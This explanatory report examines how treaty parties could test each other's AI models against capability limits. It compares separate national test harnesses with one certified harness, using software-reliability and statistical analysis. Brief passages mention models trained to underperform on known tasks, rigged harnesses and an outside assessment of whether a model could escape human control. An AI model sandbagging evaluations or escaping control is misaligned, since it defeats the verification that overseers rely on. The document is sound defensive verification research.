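# Separate national tools or one certified tool for testing AI models under a treaty

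## Two ways for treaty parties to test each other's AI models

An international agreement on artificial intelligence could limit what AI models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, are able to do. The limit could be a test score. For example, the agreement could bar parties from releasing a model that solves more than half the tasks in a test of breaking into computer networks. That maximum score is the treaty limit. The state whose model is being tested is the host state, and the state checking whether the model stays within the limit is the inspecting state. In a treaty between two powers with large AI industries, each would take both roles in turn.

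*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, gives two examples of possible rules. One would require new models to be tested for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and the other would require a model to score below some figure on a risk evaluation. The paper splits verification into four tasks for inspectors: confirming that a model and its outputs were produced as the host state declared, that the evaluation results are right, that the known data centres have no unexplained activity, and that there are no hidden ones. The choice of testing software mainly affects whether the evaluation results are right, and even a perfect test would miss a stronger model held in a hidden data centre.

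Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries might want to evaluate each other's models, for example to make sure that capabilities are advancing slowly or to back up a claim about a particular model. They say it is difficult to get hold of the right model, keep the process secure for both sides, and have tests that measure what they should.

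Each state could write its own software for testing AI models and compare results with the others, or all of them could examine and approve a single program. No treaty yet requires either, so most of the evidence on which approach works better comes from other fields.

### What happens inside a harness

A harness is the software that gives a model its test tasks, runs it, and scores the answers. The measured score depends on the harness as well as the model. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 50 percent on a set of 200 network break-in tasks. When everything works properly, the host state's model solves 104 of them, or 52 percent, which breaks the treaty.

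The harness first loads the task set. Each task is a written problem with a practice computer that the model has to get into. Suppose ten of the practice computers fail to start, and the model would have solved six of those tasks. Its score drops from 104 out of 200 to 98, or 49 percent, and it passes. If the harness leaves those ten tasks out of the total, the score is 98 out of 190, or 51.6 percent, and the model fails again. Scores can also be misleading when every computer works. A model that saw the answers in training will score too high, and a host state that knows the tasks in advance can train its model to do badly on them.

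Results may also depend on the prompt, the text that sets the model to work. A one-line instruction may get less out of a model than one that tells it to make a plan and keep trying after a setback. Developers also train many models to decline requests for help with hacking. Such a model might decline all 200 tasks and score zero, and that score would not reflect what it can do.

The harness then gives the model its tools: a command line and perhaps a web browser or a place to run code. A model without a command line can break into very few systems. If the command line silently cuts off the end of every long reply, the fault is harder to notice, because the model continues with incomplete information and the run looks normal from outside.

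Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. A harness usually stops a run when it reaches a set token limit. If five of the 104 solutions need more tokens than the limit allows, the score is 99 out of 200, or 49.5 percent.

When the model finishes, the harness has to find the answer in the model's output. Suppose the proof of success is a password stored on the practice computer, and the harness searches for it after the words "final answer". If the model gives the right password in the middle of a sentence on seven tasks, the search misses all seven, and the score is 48.5 percent.

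Scoring comes last, and the result depends partly on whether the harness gives the model one attempt at each task or several. A model that solves a task on 30 percent of its attempts will probably fail it if it gets one try. With ten independent tries, and credit for any success, its chance of passing is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Both methods are valid, but the first measures what the model usually does and the second measures what a patient attacker could get from it.

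Elicitation is the effort to draw out the best a model can do through the prompt, tools and settings. Most mistakes in a harness weaken elicitation and lower the score, which favours the host state. Some mistakes raise the score instead, such as a scoring program that accepts wrong answers or a practice computer with the password left in plain view.

The half-dropped replies and the missed passwords described above are mistakes that any competent reviewer would want fixed, but the token limit and the number of attempts are choices that two careful teams could make differently. A treaty would need a specification, a document that defines what the program must do, to settle those choices. Without one, two states could report 46 and 53 percent for the same model without either making a mistake, and they would learn very little from comparing the two numbers.

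### Three arrangements

With separate national tools, each state builds and runs its own test harness, and the parties compare the results. With one jointly certified tool, all parties examine and approve a single harness and accept its results. A mixed arrangement shares some parts and keeps others separate. For example, the parties might agree on one specification and write two separate programs that follow it. Or a single harness might run the model and record everything it does, and each state could then score that record with its own software.

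Separate tools appeal to states that distrust each other. The inspecting state can believe the score without trusting any foreign code, because its own engineers wrote the program that produced it. Comparing the results of two programs may also reveal mistakes in either one. In the invented case, a harness that misses seven passwords reports 48.5 percent and another that finds them reports 52, so people look for the cause of the gap. This works only if the two teams do not make the same mistakes on the same tasks. Software engineers have tested whether that holds in experiments on N-version programming, in which teams separately write programs to the same specification and compare their outputs.

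A single tool has the advantage of producing one number. Experts from every party review the same code, so they can examine it more closely than if they had to split their time between two programs. A state that has approved the tool also has weaker grounds for disputing the result. Rival states have set some precedent in arms control by working together on equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads, and government AI institutes have already tested models jointly. The drawback is that a mistake the reviewers miss affects every later test, with no second result to reveal it.

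The research proposals leave open whether the parties should use one shared tool or two national ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a chip that run only an approved program and hide its data even from the machine's owner. These could let "mutually approved code" run on a model without showing either party the other's secrets. That code could be one shared tool, or it could be two national harnesses run in turn, as long as each side had approved the other's.

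Baker and colleagues recommend six largely independent layers of verification, each able in its full form to verify compliance alone. Their recommendation lends only modest support to using separate harnesses, because the layers differ in kind. They include security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Two harnesses that do the same job from the same specification have many more ways of failing together than a whistleblower and a power sensor do.

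### Four tests of an arrangement

Any of these arrangements has to catch honest mistakes, resist rigging, protect secrets, and settle disputes. An arrangement can do one of these well and another badly.

Honest mistakes are made without meaning harm, like the one in the invented case that put the score on the wrong side of the limit. Their importance depends on how likely they are to remain uncorrected when the parties act on the result.

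Rigging is deliberate. A host state wants a low score for its own model. An inspecting state may want a high one, to embarrass a rival or slow it down. Either could hide a few lines in a harness that shift the result under conditions only it knows about. A host state could also leave the harness alone and put forward a weaker model than the one it uses. No choice between one tool and two cures that, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat the identity of the model as a problem in itself. They suggest checking that the code and weights under evaluation match those in training or deployment. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever copies them has the model.)

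Both sides have secrets to protect. The host state worries that its model's weights and the methods used to produce them will leak. The inspecting state may want to keep its test tasks secret, because a host that has seen them can train its model to pass them, and because good tasks for testing weapons knowledge contain some of that knowledge themselves.

Disputes will arise under any arrangement. Two tools can give results on opposite sides of the limit. With one tool, a state that dislikes the result can still claim that the program has a flaw nobody noticed when the state signed. Baker and colleagues point to a partial remedy from nuclear non-proliferation, where other states may presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. This helps when a state locks out inspectors, but not when both sides have cooperated fully and honestly reached different results.

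### Authentication and host certification

Arms control specialists have long used two terms for the checks that a measuring device must pass before rivals will rely on it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, defines both. For authentication, the inspecting state must confirm that the device and its data are trustworthy. For certification, the host state must confirm that the device protects sensitive information and does not disrupt the site. This report calls the second check "host certification" to distinguish it from the joint certification of a single tool.

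Either check is fairly simple on its own. Doing both is harder because whichever side handles the device last could alter it after the other side has finished inspecting it, so each side wants to go last.

In the Los Alamos solution, the two sides develop the device together, and the host then certifies several copies. The inspecting party picks one at random for the visit and takes at least one more home, where its engineers can examine the hardware at leisure. Any spares stay under joint seal. Both sides test the chosen device before they use it. The host cannot tell in advance which copy will end up in a foreign laboratory, so tampering with any of them risks discovery.

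Part of this is easier with a harness, because software can be copied exactly. Both sides can compute a short digital fingerprint of the approved program, which changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare it with the fingerprint of the program about to run. The dispute over last access then becomes about the computer running the program, since a doctored machine can report the right fingerprint and run something else. Trusted execution environments are meant to prevent this, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, which is the opponent in a treaty of this kind.

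Host certification and joint certification commit states to different things. When a host state certifies an inspector's harness, it accepts that the harness can run beside its model without stealing anything. It does not accept that the score will be right, and it can still reject the result. Under joint certification, every party also commits to accepting the result.

Separate tools require more trust than the short argument for them suggests. The inspecting state can believe its own score without reading foreign code, but the host state still has to give foreign code access to its most valuable model. The host will want to read that code first, and doing so may show it how to beat the test.

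### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for such a treaty, have only just begun to discuss AI. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue. Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to the United States. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' wording. The two versions match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes AI. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, Xinhua, gives the same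 outcomes. Neither government's wording mentions testing models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would call for using the communication channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, wrote that AI safety talks had been due on the sidelines of the meeting, and that China's official account devoted one line to them, about closer coordination and keeping AI "always under human control". There is no published text of the guardrails, so they contain nothing that a test could check.

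US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim, that the leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. In the same interview, carried by AsiaOne in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he called an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, and a harness that measures a model's abilities could not show whether a commander had approved a strike.

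Thorbecke expects more from self-interest than from a treaty, and there is some evidence for this among Chinese companies. Tencent published independent evaluations of the severe risks of its Hy4 model, and DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. These voluntary tests still fall short of letting a rival government test the models.

Britain's plan goes further on checking. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. One of the compact's four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The others cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, and beneficial use. The announcement has no provision for one government to test another's models,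 but it does offer other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. An early chance to find out whether it has that support will come in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards for discussion before then. If those standards cover how to run a test as well as what to test for, they could become a first draft of the specification that either kind of tool would need.

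## Why independently written programs can fail together

Engineers protect machines against worn-out parts by installing spares. A plant with three identical pumps is much safer than a plant with one, because all three rarely break down on the same day. Spare copies of a program don't help in the same way, because software fails from programmers' mistakes rather than wear, and every copy contains the same mistakes. In 1978 the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program, in the hope that they would make different mistakes.

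Each team's program is called a version. A fault is a mistake in a version's code, and a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A program that fails on an input will normally fail on it every time, so the chance of failure depends on which inputs turn up. Two versions fail independently if the failure of one does not change the probability that the other fails. If each fails with probability p, independent versions fail together with probability p². For example, if each fails on one input in a thousand, both fail on one in a million. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that independence is a much stronger assumption than the idea that separate teams will make different mistakes.

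A harness's input could be the record of what a model did on one task, and its output could be a verdict on whether the model solved it. If two national harnesses each got one verdict in a thousand wrong, and their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong verdict once in a million. Joint review of a single tool could hardly achieve such a low error rate.

### Some inputs are harder than others

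Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs are unlikely to fail independently even when the teams writing them have no contact. Their model starts from all the programs that teams might write to a given specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. For a harness that looks for passwords, θ would be close to 0 for a record with the password alone on the last line, and higher for a record with the password broken across two lines.

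Take one version and one input at random. The chance of a failure is the average of θ over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, which statisticians write as E[θ]. Now take a second version, chosen separately from the first. On a particular input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

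E[θ]² is the p² that independence predicts. Var(θ), the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up is equally hard. Whenever some of those inputs are harder than others, separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the point with two coins. Each has a 0.4 chance of landing tails under one condition and a 0.6 chance under another. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 for independent coins. Neither coin affects the other, but if one lands tails, the second condition is probably in force, which makes tails more likely for the other coin too. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software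 design diversity*, explain software failures in the same way. When one version fails, the input was probably hard, so the other version is more likely to have failed too.

The word "independent" can therefore describe either how the teams work or how their programs fail, and the two are easy to confuse. In the model, the teams work independently, but their programs' failures are still linked. Keeping two national teams apart makes only their work independent.

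### A worked example

Suppose θ is 0.5 on 1 percent of inputs and 0.001 on the rest. One version then fails on

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

of inputs, or about 0.6 percent. Two versions fail together on

0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025

of inputs, or 0.25 percent. Independence would give 0.00599², or about 0.0036 percent, so the joint failures are about 70 times as common as it predicts. Nearly all of them come from the hard 1 percent.

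Whether a comparison reveals these failures depends on the kind of output. If each version reports a long number, two wrong answers will often differ. McAllister, Sun and Vouk point out in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (1987) that wrong yes/no answers always agree, because there is only one way to be wrong. Verdicts on whether a model solved a task are yes/no answers. When one harness in the example gets a verdict wrong, the other gives the same wrong verdict with probability 0.0025 ÷ 0.00599, so comparing the two would miss about 42 percent of the first harness's failures.

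The parties could improve on this by making each harness report the password it found as well as the verdict. That would help when the two harnesses pick out different wrong strings, but not when both miss the password and report that there was none. McAllister and colleagues point out that, in general, a large set of possible outputs behaves like a small one if one wrong answer is much more likely than the others.

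The 42 percent comes from invented numbers, and other numbers give very different results. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on difficulty either, so they made up a distribution they thought reasonable. In it, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any version, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10 percent of versions to fail. One version then fails on about 0.02 percent of inputs, and a second version shares only about 3 percent of those failures, so comparing the two would catch the other 97 percent.

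Yet with these numbers, joint failures are about 145 times as common as independence predicts, compared with 70 times in the first example. That multiple shows how wrong the independence assumption is, but it is a poor guide to whether a second harness is worth having. To decide that, the parties need to know what share of one harness's failures the other would repeat.

The same share helps compare separate national tools with one jointly certified tool. In the first example, a single harness gives a wrong verdict on 0.6 percent of records, and two harnesses agree on a wrong verdict on 0.25 percent. If joint review removed the faults behind 58 percent of the single harness's failures, the single tool would leave no more unnoticed errors than the pair. With Eckhardt and Lee's distribution, the review would have to remove the faults behind 97 percent. Both figures assume that the parties settle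 every disagreement between two harnesses correctly, which favours separate tools. But reviewers may overlook the same awkward cases as the programmers did, which counts against the single tool.

### When the two teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both versions from the same pool of possible programs. Two states with different engineers, tools and habits might draw from different pools. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this case. Method A has its own difficulty function, θA, and method B has θB. The chance that a version from each fails on the same input is

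P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B as well, and negative if they tend to be easier than average for B. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The worked example shows how much this could matter. In every row below except the one where all inputs are equally hard, 1 percent of inputs are hard for each method, and the values of θ are the same as before. A single version fails on 0.6 percent of inputs in every row.

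| Hard inputs | Both versions fail | Share of one version's failures that the other repeats | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both methods | 0.25% | 42% | 70 times |
| Half of them shared | 0.13% | 21% | 35 times |
| All inputs equally hard | 0.0036% | 0.6% | equal |
| None shared | 0.0011% | 0.2% | 0.3 times |

The gain from separating the hard inputs completely is very large, but most of it disappears if the methods share even half of them.

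Bishop describes one way that two programs can avoid failing together. In an experiment with reactor protection programs, some faults in one program could only produce a wrong 1, and faults in the matching function of another could only produce a wrong 0. Since the correct output was either 1 or 0, these faults could never make both programs wrong at once. Something similar could happen with harnesses if one sometimes overlooked real solutions and the other sometimes accepted false ones. The two states' opposing interests might make this more likely. Engineers from the host state would look hardest for tasks that a harness wrongly counts as solved, and engineers from the inspecting state would look for solutions that it misses, so each side would remove a different kind of fault. This is a guess, but it seems a better source of difference than using different programming languages. Van der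 Meulen (2008) studied programs submitted to an online programming contest and found, in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, that pairing C, C++ and Pascal programs brought only a small additional gain.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They expect different methods to help somewhat, but the covariance to stay positive. They also warn that a different method can be a worse one. If method B's programs fail often enough, a pair made with A and B can be less reliable than two made with A. A state with little experience of testing AI models might contribute a harness that fails that often.

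### What pulls two harnesses together

The specification is the most obvious common influence. Bishop's review of programming experiments found that specifications were the major cause of shared faults, mainly because they were incomplete or ambiguous and programmers filled the gaps in similar ways. A treaty specification might say that a model solves a task by stating the password, without saying whether a password inside a copied error message counts. Both teams might decide that it does. If the specification itself states the wrong rule, every program that implements it correctly will produce the same wrong verdict, and comparing the programs' results will not reveal the error.

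Writing two specifications would weaken this link, but Bishop warns that they might not be equivalent. The harnesses would then disagree because they measured different things. He found more value in precise notation and in a procedure for sending every correction to all the teams. Under a treaty, that would mean letting both national teams ask questions about the specification and see the same answers, even if neither saw the other's code.

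States may also take their tasks from the same public benchmark, a published set of test problems with an answer key. An error in the key will make both harnesses score that problem wrongly, however differently their engineers wrote the scoring code. Shared software libraries can also cause joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee's formula leaves these out because it assumes that the versions fail independently on any given input. If both harnesses in the worked example relied on a library that gave wrong results on another 0.1 percent of inputs, their joint failures would rise from 0.25 to about 0.35 percent.

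The programmers, whether people or AI models, may have a common background. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) lists shared training data and related underlying models among the influences that could make AI-written programs fail together. Two governments could keep their engineers apart and still get much of their code from similar models.

Even unrelated faults can cause failures at the same time because of the job the programs do. In the reactor programs, a wrong intermediate value often had no effect because another condition had already decided the output, which Bishop calls error masking. When the masking stopped for one program, it stopped for the other as well, so errors that arose independently appeared at the same times. A harness would have a simple form of this problem, because a fault that makes it overlook passwords can affect the verdict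 only on tasks that the model has solved. If the model solves 10 percent of tasks, two unrelated faults of this kind will produce joint failures ten times as often as one would expect from their overall failure rates.

These calculations all concern averages over programs that teams might write. A particular pair of harnesses could do much better or much worse, and the parties could not work out θ without commissioning many more versions. They could, however, test both harnesses on a large set of records whose right verdicts they already know. By the calculation that Littlewood and colleagues use, about 4,600 inputs without a failure are needed for 99 percent confidence that a system fails on no more than one in a thousand. For a pair of harnesses, that means about 4,600 records with none that both get wrong. The records would also have to resemble those from real treaty tests, including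 the awkward ones.

### Detecting a failure and outvoting it

When two harnesses give different yes/no verdicts on the same record, one of them is wrong, but the comparison does not show which. With three harnesses, at least two will agree, and the parties could accept the majority verdict.

Engineers often use only two versions because they have a safe action to take when the versions disagree. Van der Meulen quotes the international safety standard IEC 61508, which describes using two versions for a system with a safe state and majority voting for a system without one. A nuclear reactor's safe state is shutdown, which either version can trigger. When a system has a safe state, two versions can be better than three. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, a pair that shuts down on any disagreement has a 1 percent chance of being unsafe. With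 three versions and majority voting, the chance that faulty versions form a majority is about 3 percent.

When two national tools disagree about whether a model solved a task, no default result is safe for both treaty parties. If the task counts as solved, every false positive in the inspecting state's harness counts against the host state, and a dishonest inspecting state has a reason to create disagreements. If it counts as unsolved, the host state has that incentive instead. The parties could agree on either rule in advance, but they would be deciding which of them is harmed by errors, which is a political question.

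A third state's harness would break ties, but it would not necessarily make the verdicts much more accurate. On the hard 1 percent of inputs in the worked example, each version is wrong half the time, and so is a majority of three. Voting reduces the overall failure rate only from 0.6 to 0.5 percent. On inputs where more than half of all versions fail, voting raises the failure rate. If θ is 0.6, for example, the majority is wrong about 65 percent of the time. A third harness helps more if any one of the three can trigger an investigation. A failure then goes unnoticed only if all three are wrong, which happens on about 0.125 percent of inputs, half the figure for two.

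Two states can spend a week investigating one disputed task under a treaty, whereas an aircraft's computers have to act at once. If a harness overlooked a password, engineers from both sides can find it in the record without relying on a majority vote among harnesses. If the dispute is about what the specification means, the record will not settle it, and a third harness would only add another interpretation. The parties also need to have scored the same record, because a model that tries the same task twice may succeed once and fail once, and two harnesses scoring different attempts can both be right and still disagree.

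## Comparing two test scores near a treaty limit

A treaty limit converts a test score into a yes-or-no result, so two nearly equal scores can lead to opposite results. For example, scores of 49.8 and 50.2 percent for the same model fall on opposite sides of a 50 percent limit. Two test harnesses can differ this much even when neither is faulty, because of rounding in the computation or chance in the choice of tasks.

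### Correct programs on opposite sides of a threshold

Computers store most fractions to a limited number of digits, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. The difference matters little until a program compares its total with a fixed threshold. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) showed in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* that fault-free versions can then produce completely different outputs.

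*Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, gives an example with three versions of a program. Each version calculates a quantity from a sensor reading and compares it with a constant. Two get a value just below the constant and the third gets a value just above it, so the third takes a different path through the program. The other two then make a second comparison and take different paths after it. The system now has three different outputs, all acceptable, and no majority.

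Adding a tolerance moves the threshold but still leaves close scores on either side of it with different results. If the limit is 50 percent and the parties allow one extra point, scores of 49.8 and 50.2 both pass, but 50.9 passes and 51.1 fails. Rounding has the same problem at the boundary between one rounded value and the next. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no method avoids this problem if each program has to apply it without communicating with the others. For example, if a method always gave neighbouring whole numbers the same result, 1 would match 2, 2 would match 3, and so on. Every number would then have the same result, and the comparison would be meaningless.

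Counting 201 tasks out of 400 involves no rounding, but a harness may make earlier comparisons whose results could change with a small difference. It might stop a run after exactly an hour, or count a long answer as correct if its grade is above 0.7. The AI model also makes a comparison like this every time it writes a token. It calculates a number for each possible next token and, in the simplest setting, picks the token with the highest number.

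*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of six small models run on identical hardware with numbers stored in two different 16-bit formats. Between 49 and 100 percent of prompts produced different text. The texts usually diverged where the top two tokens were almost tied, and one changed token often altered everything after it. Rounding the numbers more coarsely before comparing them had no effect, as expected from the 1989 proof.

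How much this affects a score depends on the test. For one of the models, 19 percent of answers to school maths problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On programming problems, only 26 percent of the same model's outputs matched exactly, but 98 percent got the same pass or fail result.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of prompts processed together. Across the 12 set-ups, one model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a short mathematics competition test and about 1 point on a test of 500 problems. Using 32-bit numbers removed the variation on the competition test, though Du and colleagues found that full 32-bit calculation made their models 38 percent slower. These were all small models, and larger ones may behave differently. A treaty specification should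 still fix the number format and the hardware, or the parties may spend weeks looking for a fault that does not exist.

### How far luck moves a score

Suppose the limit is 50 percent and a model's true score is 48 percent, meaning that it would solve 48 percent of a very large pool of suitable tasks. Each state draws its own 400 tasks from that pool, and both harnesses work perfectly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true value:

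√(0.48 × 0.52 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The limit is 2 points, or 0.8 standard errors, above the true score. On a normal curve, 21 percent of results fall above the limit, so each tool wrongly reports a breach 21 percent of the time. The chance that exactly one of the two tools reports a breach is 2 × 0.21 × 0.79, or about one in three.

This problem affects only models near the limit. If a model's true score were 40 percent, each tool would report a breach only about twice in 100,000 tests. But a state that wants all the capability a treaty allows will build models close to the limit, so close cases may be common.

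The figure of 2.5 points is also correct only if the tasks are unrelated. If 400 tasks come from 40 practice networks, a model that can solve one task on a network may solve all ten. Miller found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one reading test three times as large.

Two states' tasks may also differ in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to one student taking this year's exam and another taking last year's. If the average difficulty differs, the scores will differ too, no matter how many tasks each state runs. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend statistical models that can estimate the difficulty of individual tasks. The states could use such estimates to balance their task sets, but they would first need results from models that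 had attempted both sets.

### Can the gap between two scores expose a faulty tool?

Chance alone can produce a gap between two scores, so the parties need a rule for when to suspect a fault. If each score has a standard error of 2.5 points, the standard error of the gap is √(2.5² + 2.5²), or 3.5 points. A common rule is to suspect a fault only if the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 6.9 points. Two faultless tools would exceed that limit 5 percent of the time.

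The rule misses most faults large enough to matter. Suppose one harness overlooks some passwords and scores models 5 points too low. A model at 54 percent would then look compliant, but the gap between the two scores would exceed the 6.9-point threshold only 29 percent of the time. If each test used 1,600 tasks, the threshold would fall to 3.5 points and the rule would catch the fault 81 percent of the time.

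Comparing each tool with a more precise reference would help a little. Steele and Douglas (2008), in *Establishing confidence from measurement comparisons*, note that measurement scientists traditionally use a reference with about a quarter of the uncertainty. For a tool that runs 400 tasks, the reference would need 16 times as many, or 6,400, and the comparison would still miss a 5-point fault about half the time.

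A small gap between the scores is weak evidence that both tools work. With 400 tasks each, even identical scores are compatible with a true difference of nearly 7 points in either direction. To show that the tools agree, the parties would have to decide beforehand how large a difference they can accept, then run enough tasks to rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses limits of this kind and compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. It builds on an earlier method that added cases with a known real difference. Treaty parties could run both checks with a model that each side already has, and plant a fault in one harness to see whether the comparison detects it.

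More tasks can also create false accusations. Some harnesses use another AI model to grade answers, and the scores depend on which model grades and how its instructions are worded. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard errors which ignore these choices were 53 to 70 percent too small in tests on safety and political ideology. Adding tasks does not average out these differences. If two reasonable grading methods differ by 2 points, the 1.96 rule flags the difference 9 percent of the time with 400 tasks each, 21 percent with 1,600 and 81 percent with 10,000.

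*Best Practice*, by the government AI institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria and graders the same whenever they compare results, but allows prompts to vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do. If two national tools followed this advice, they would use the same grading rules, and much of any remaining gap between their scores would reflect how well each team had drawn out the model's abilities.

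### Running both tools on the same tasks

The parties can remove much of the noise by giving both tools the same tasks and comparing the results item by item. Miller's formula for the variance of the gap is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where A and B are the two results on a task. Shared difficulty makes the covariance positive, which helps here because it makes the gap less noisy. A model that gives a different answer each time it attempts a task adds more noise, but averaging several attempts reduces it. Wang calculates the effect for comparisons between two models on a set of 164 programming problems. The smallest difference that stands out from noise falls from 11 points with separate questions to 8 with shared ones, and to between 2 and 4 with shared questions and averaging.

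Two harnesses testing the same model should gain at least as much. The table below uses the 400-task example and assumes, as one of Miller's examples does, that a third of the variation in results comes from differences in task difficulty. The last two columns are for faultless tools and a model at 48 percent.

| What the two tools share | Standard error of the gap | Chance of catching a 5-point fault | Verdicts conflict | Both wrongly report a breach |
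|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5 points | 29% | 33% | 4% |
| Tasks, with one attempt each | 2.9 points | 41% | 27% | 8% |
| Tasks, with ten attempts each | 0.9 points | Over 99% | 8% | 6% |
| Records of the same runs | 0 | Almost 100%, for scoring faults | 0% | 21% |

Most of the gain from ten attempts depends on sharing the tasks. With different tasks, ten attempts each would catch the fault only 61 percent of the time.

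Scoring the same records with both programs is the most sensitive comparison, because two correct programs should agree on every record. A 5-point fault would produce about 20 conflicting verdicts, which engineers could examine to look for the cause. A fault affecting only 1 percent of records would still produce at least one conflict 98 percent of the time. Item-by-item comparison also finds errors that don't show up in the totals. If one program misses ten real solutions and the other misses twenty but accepts ten false ones, both report the same total.

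When both tools score the same records, their results are not independent. An unlucky set of tasks skews both results equally, so both tools wrongly report a breach 21 percent of the time instead of 4 percent, and their agreement gives no extra evidence about the model. Sharing the records also hides any fault in the software that ran the model, such as a command line that cuts off long replies. If the states share tasks, at least one of them must reveal its own.

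The parties could use one set of tasks to check their harnesses and another to measure the model. They could compare the harnesses on shared tasks until they had explained every conflicting result, then run the real test on fresh tasks. The random errors in the test scores would be largely independent, and the parties would already have removed the faults that the shared tasks could reveal.

### Turning two scores into one verdict

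The treaty needs a rule for close results, however well the tools work. The next table again assumes 400 different tasks per tool. It shows the chance of wrongly accusing a model whose true score is 48 percent and of wrongly clearing one whose true score is 52 percent. In the last column, one harness reads 5 points low, which in the single-tool case is the only harness.

| Rule | Model at 48% wrongly accused | Model at 52% wrongly cleared | Model at 52% wrongly cleared, with one faulty tool |
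|---|---|---|---|
| One tool runs all 800 tasks | 13% | 13% | 96% |
| Either tool can find a breach | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| Both tools must find a breach | 4% | 38% | 91% |
| Average the two scores | 13% | 13% | 61% |
| Rerun both on new tasks until they agree | 7% | 7% | 67% |
| A faultless third tool breaks ties | 12% | 12% | 34% |

If neither tool has faults, averaging their scores is no more accurate than running one tool on the same total number of tasks. A second tool is worth its cost only if review is likely to miss faults, and its value then depends heavily on the rule for comparing the two scores.

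Accepting a breach finding from either tool makes false accusations more likely, but a tool that reads low cannot clear a model by itself. Requiring both tools to find a breach protects the host state from false accusations but makes missed breaches more likely. It also lets one low-reading tool block almost every finding, which a host state could exploit. If the faulty tool reads 5 points high instead, a model with a true score of 48 percent would be wrongly accused 91 percent of the time under the either-tool rule and 19 percent of the time under the both-tools rule.

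Averaging the two scores balances their errors when both tools work, but if one tool is faulty, half of its error remains in the average. Averaging is also a poor choice if one team got more out of the model. When the limit concerns the best a model can do, the higher score may be closer to the truth. But always taking the higher score gives a result that is about 1.4 points too high on average, even when both tools work, because of random error.

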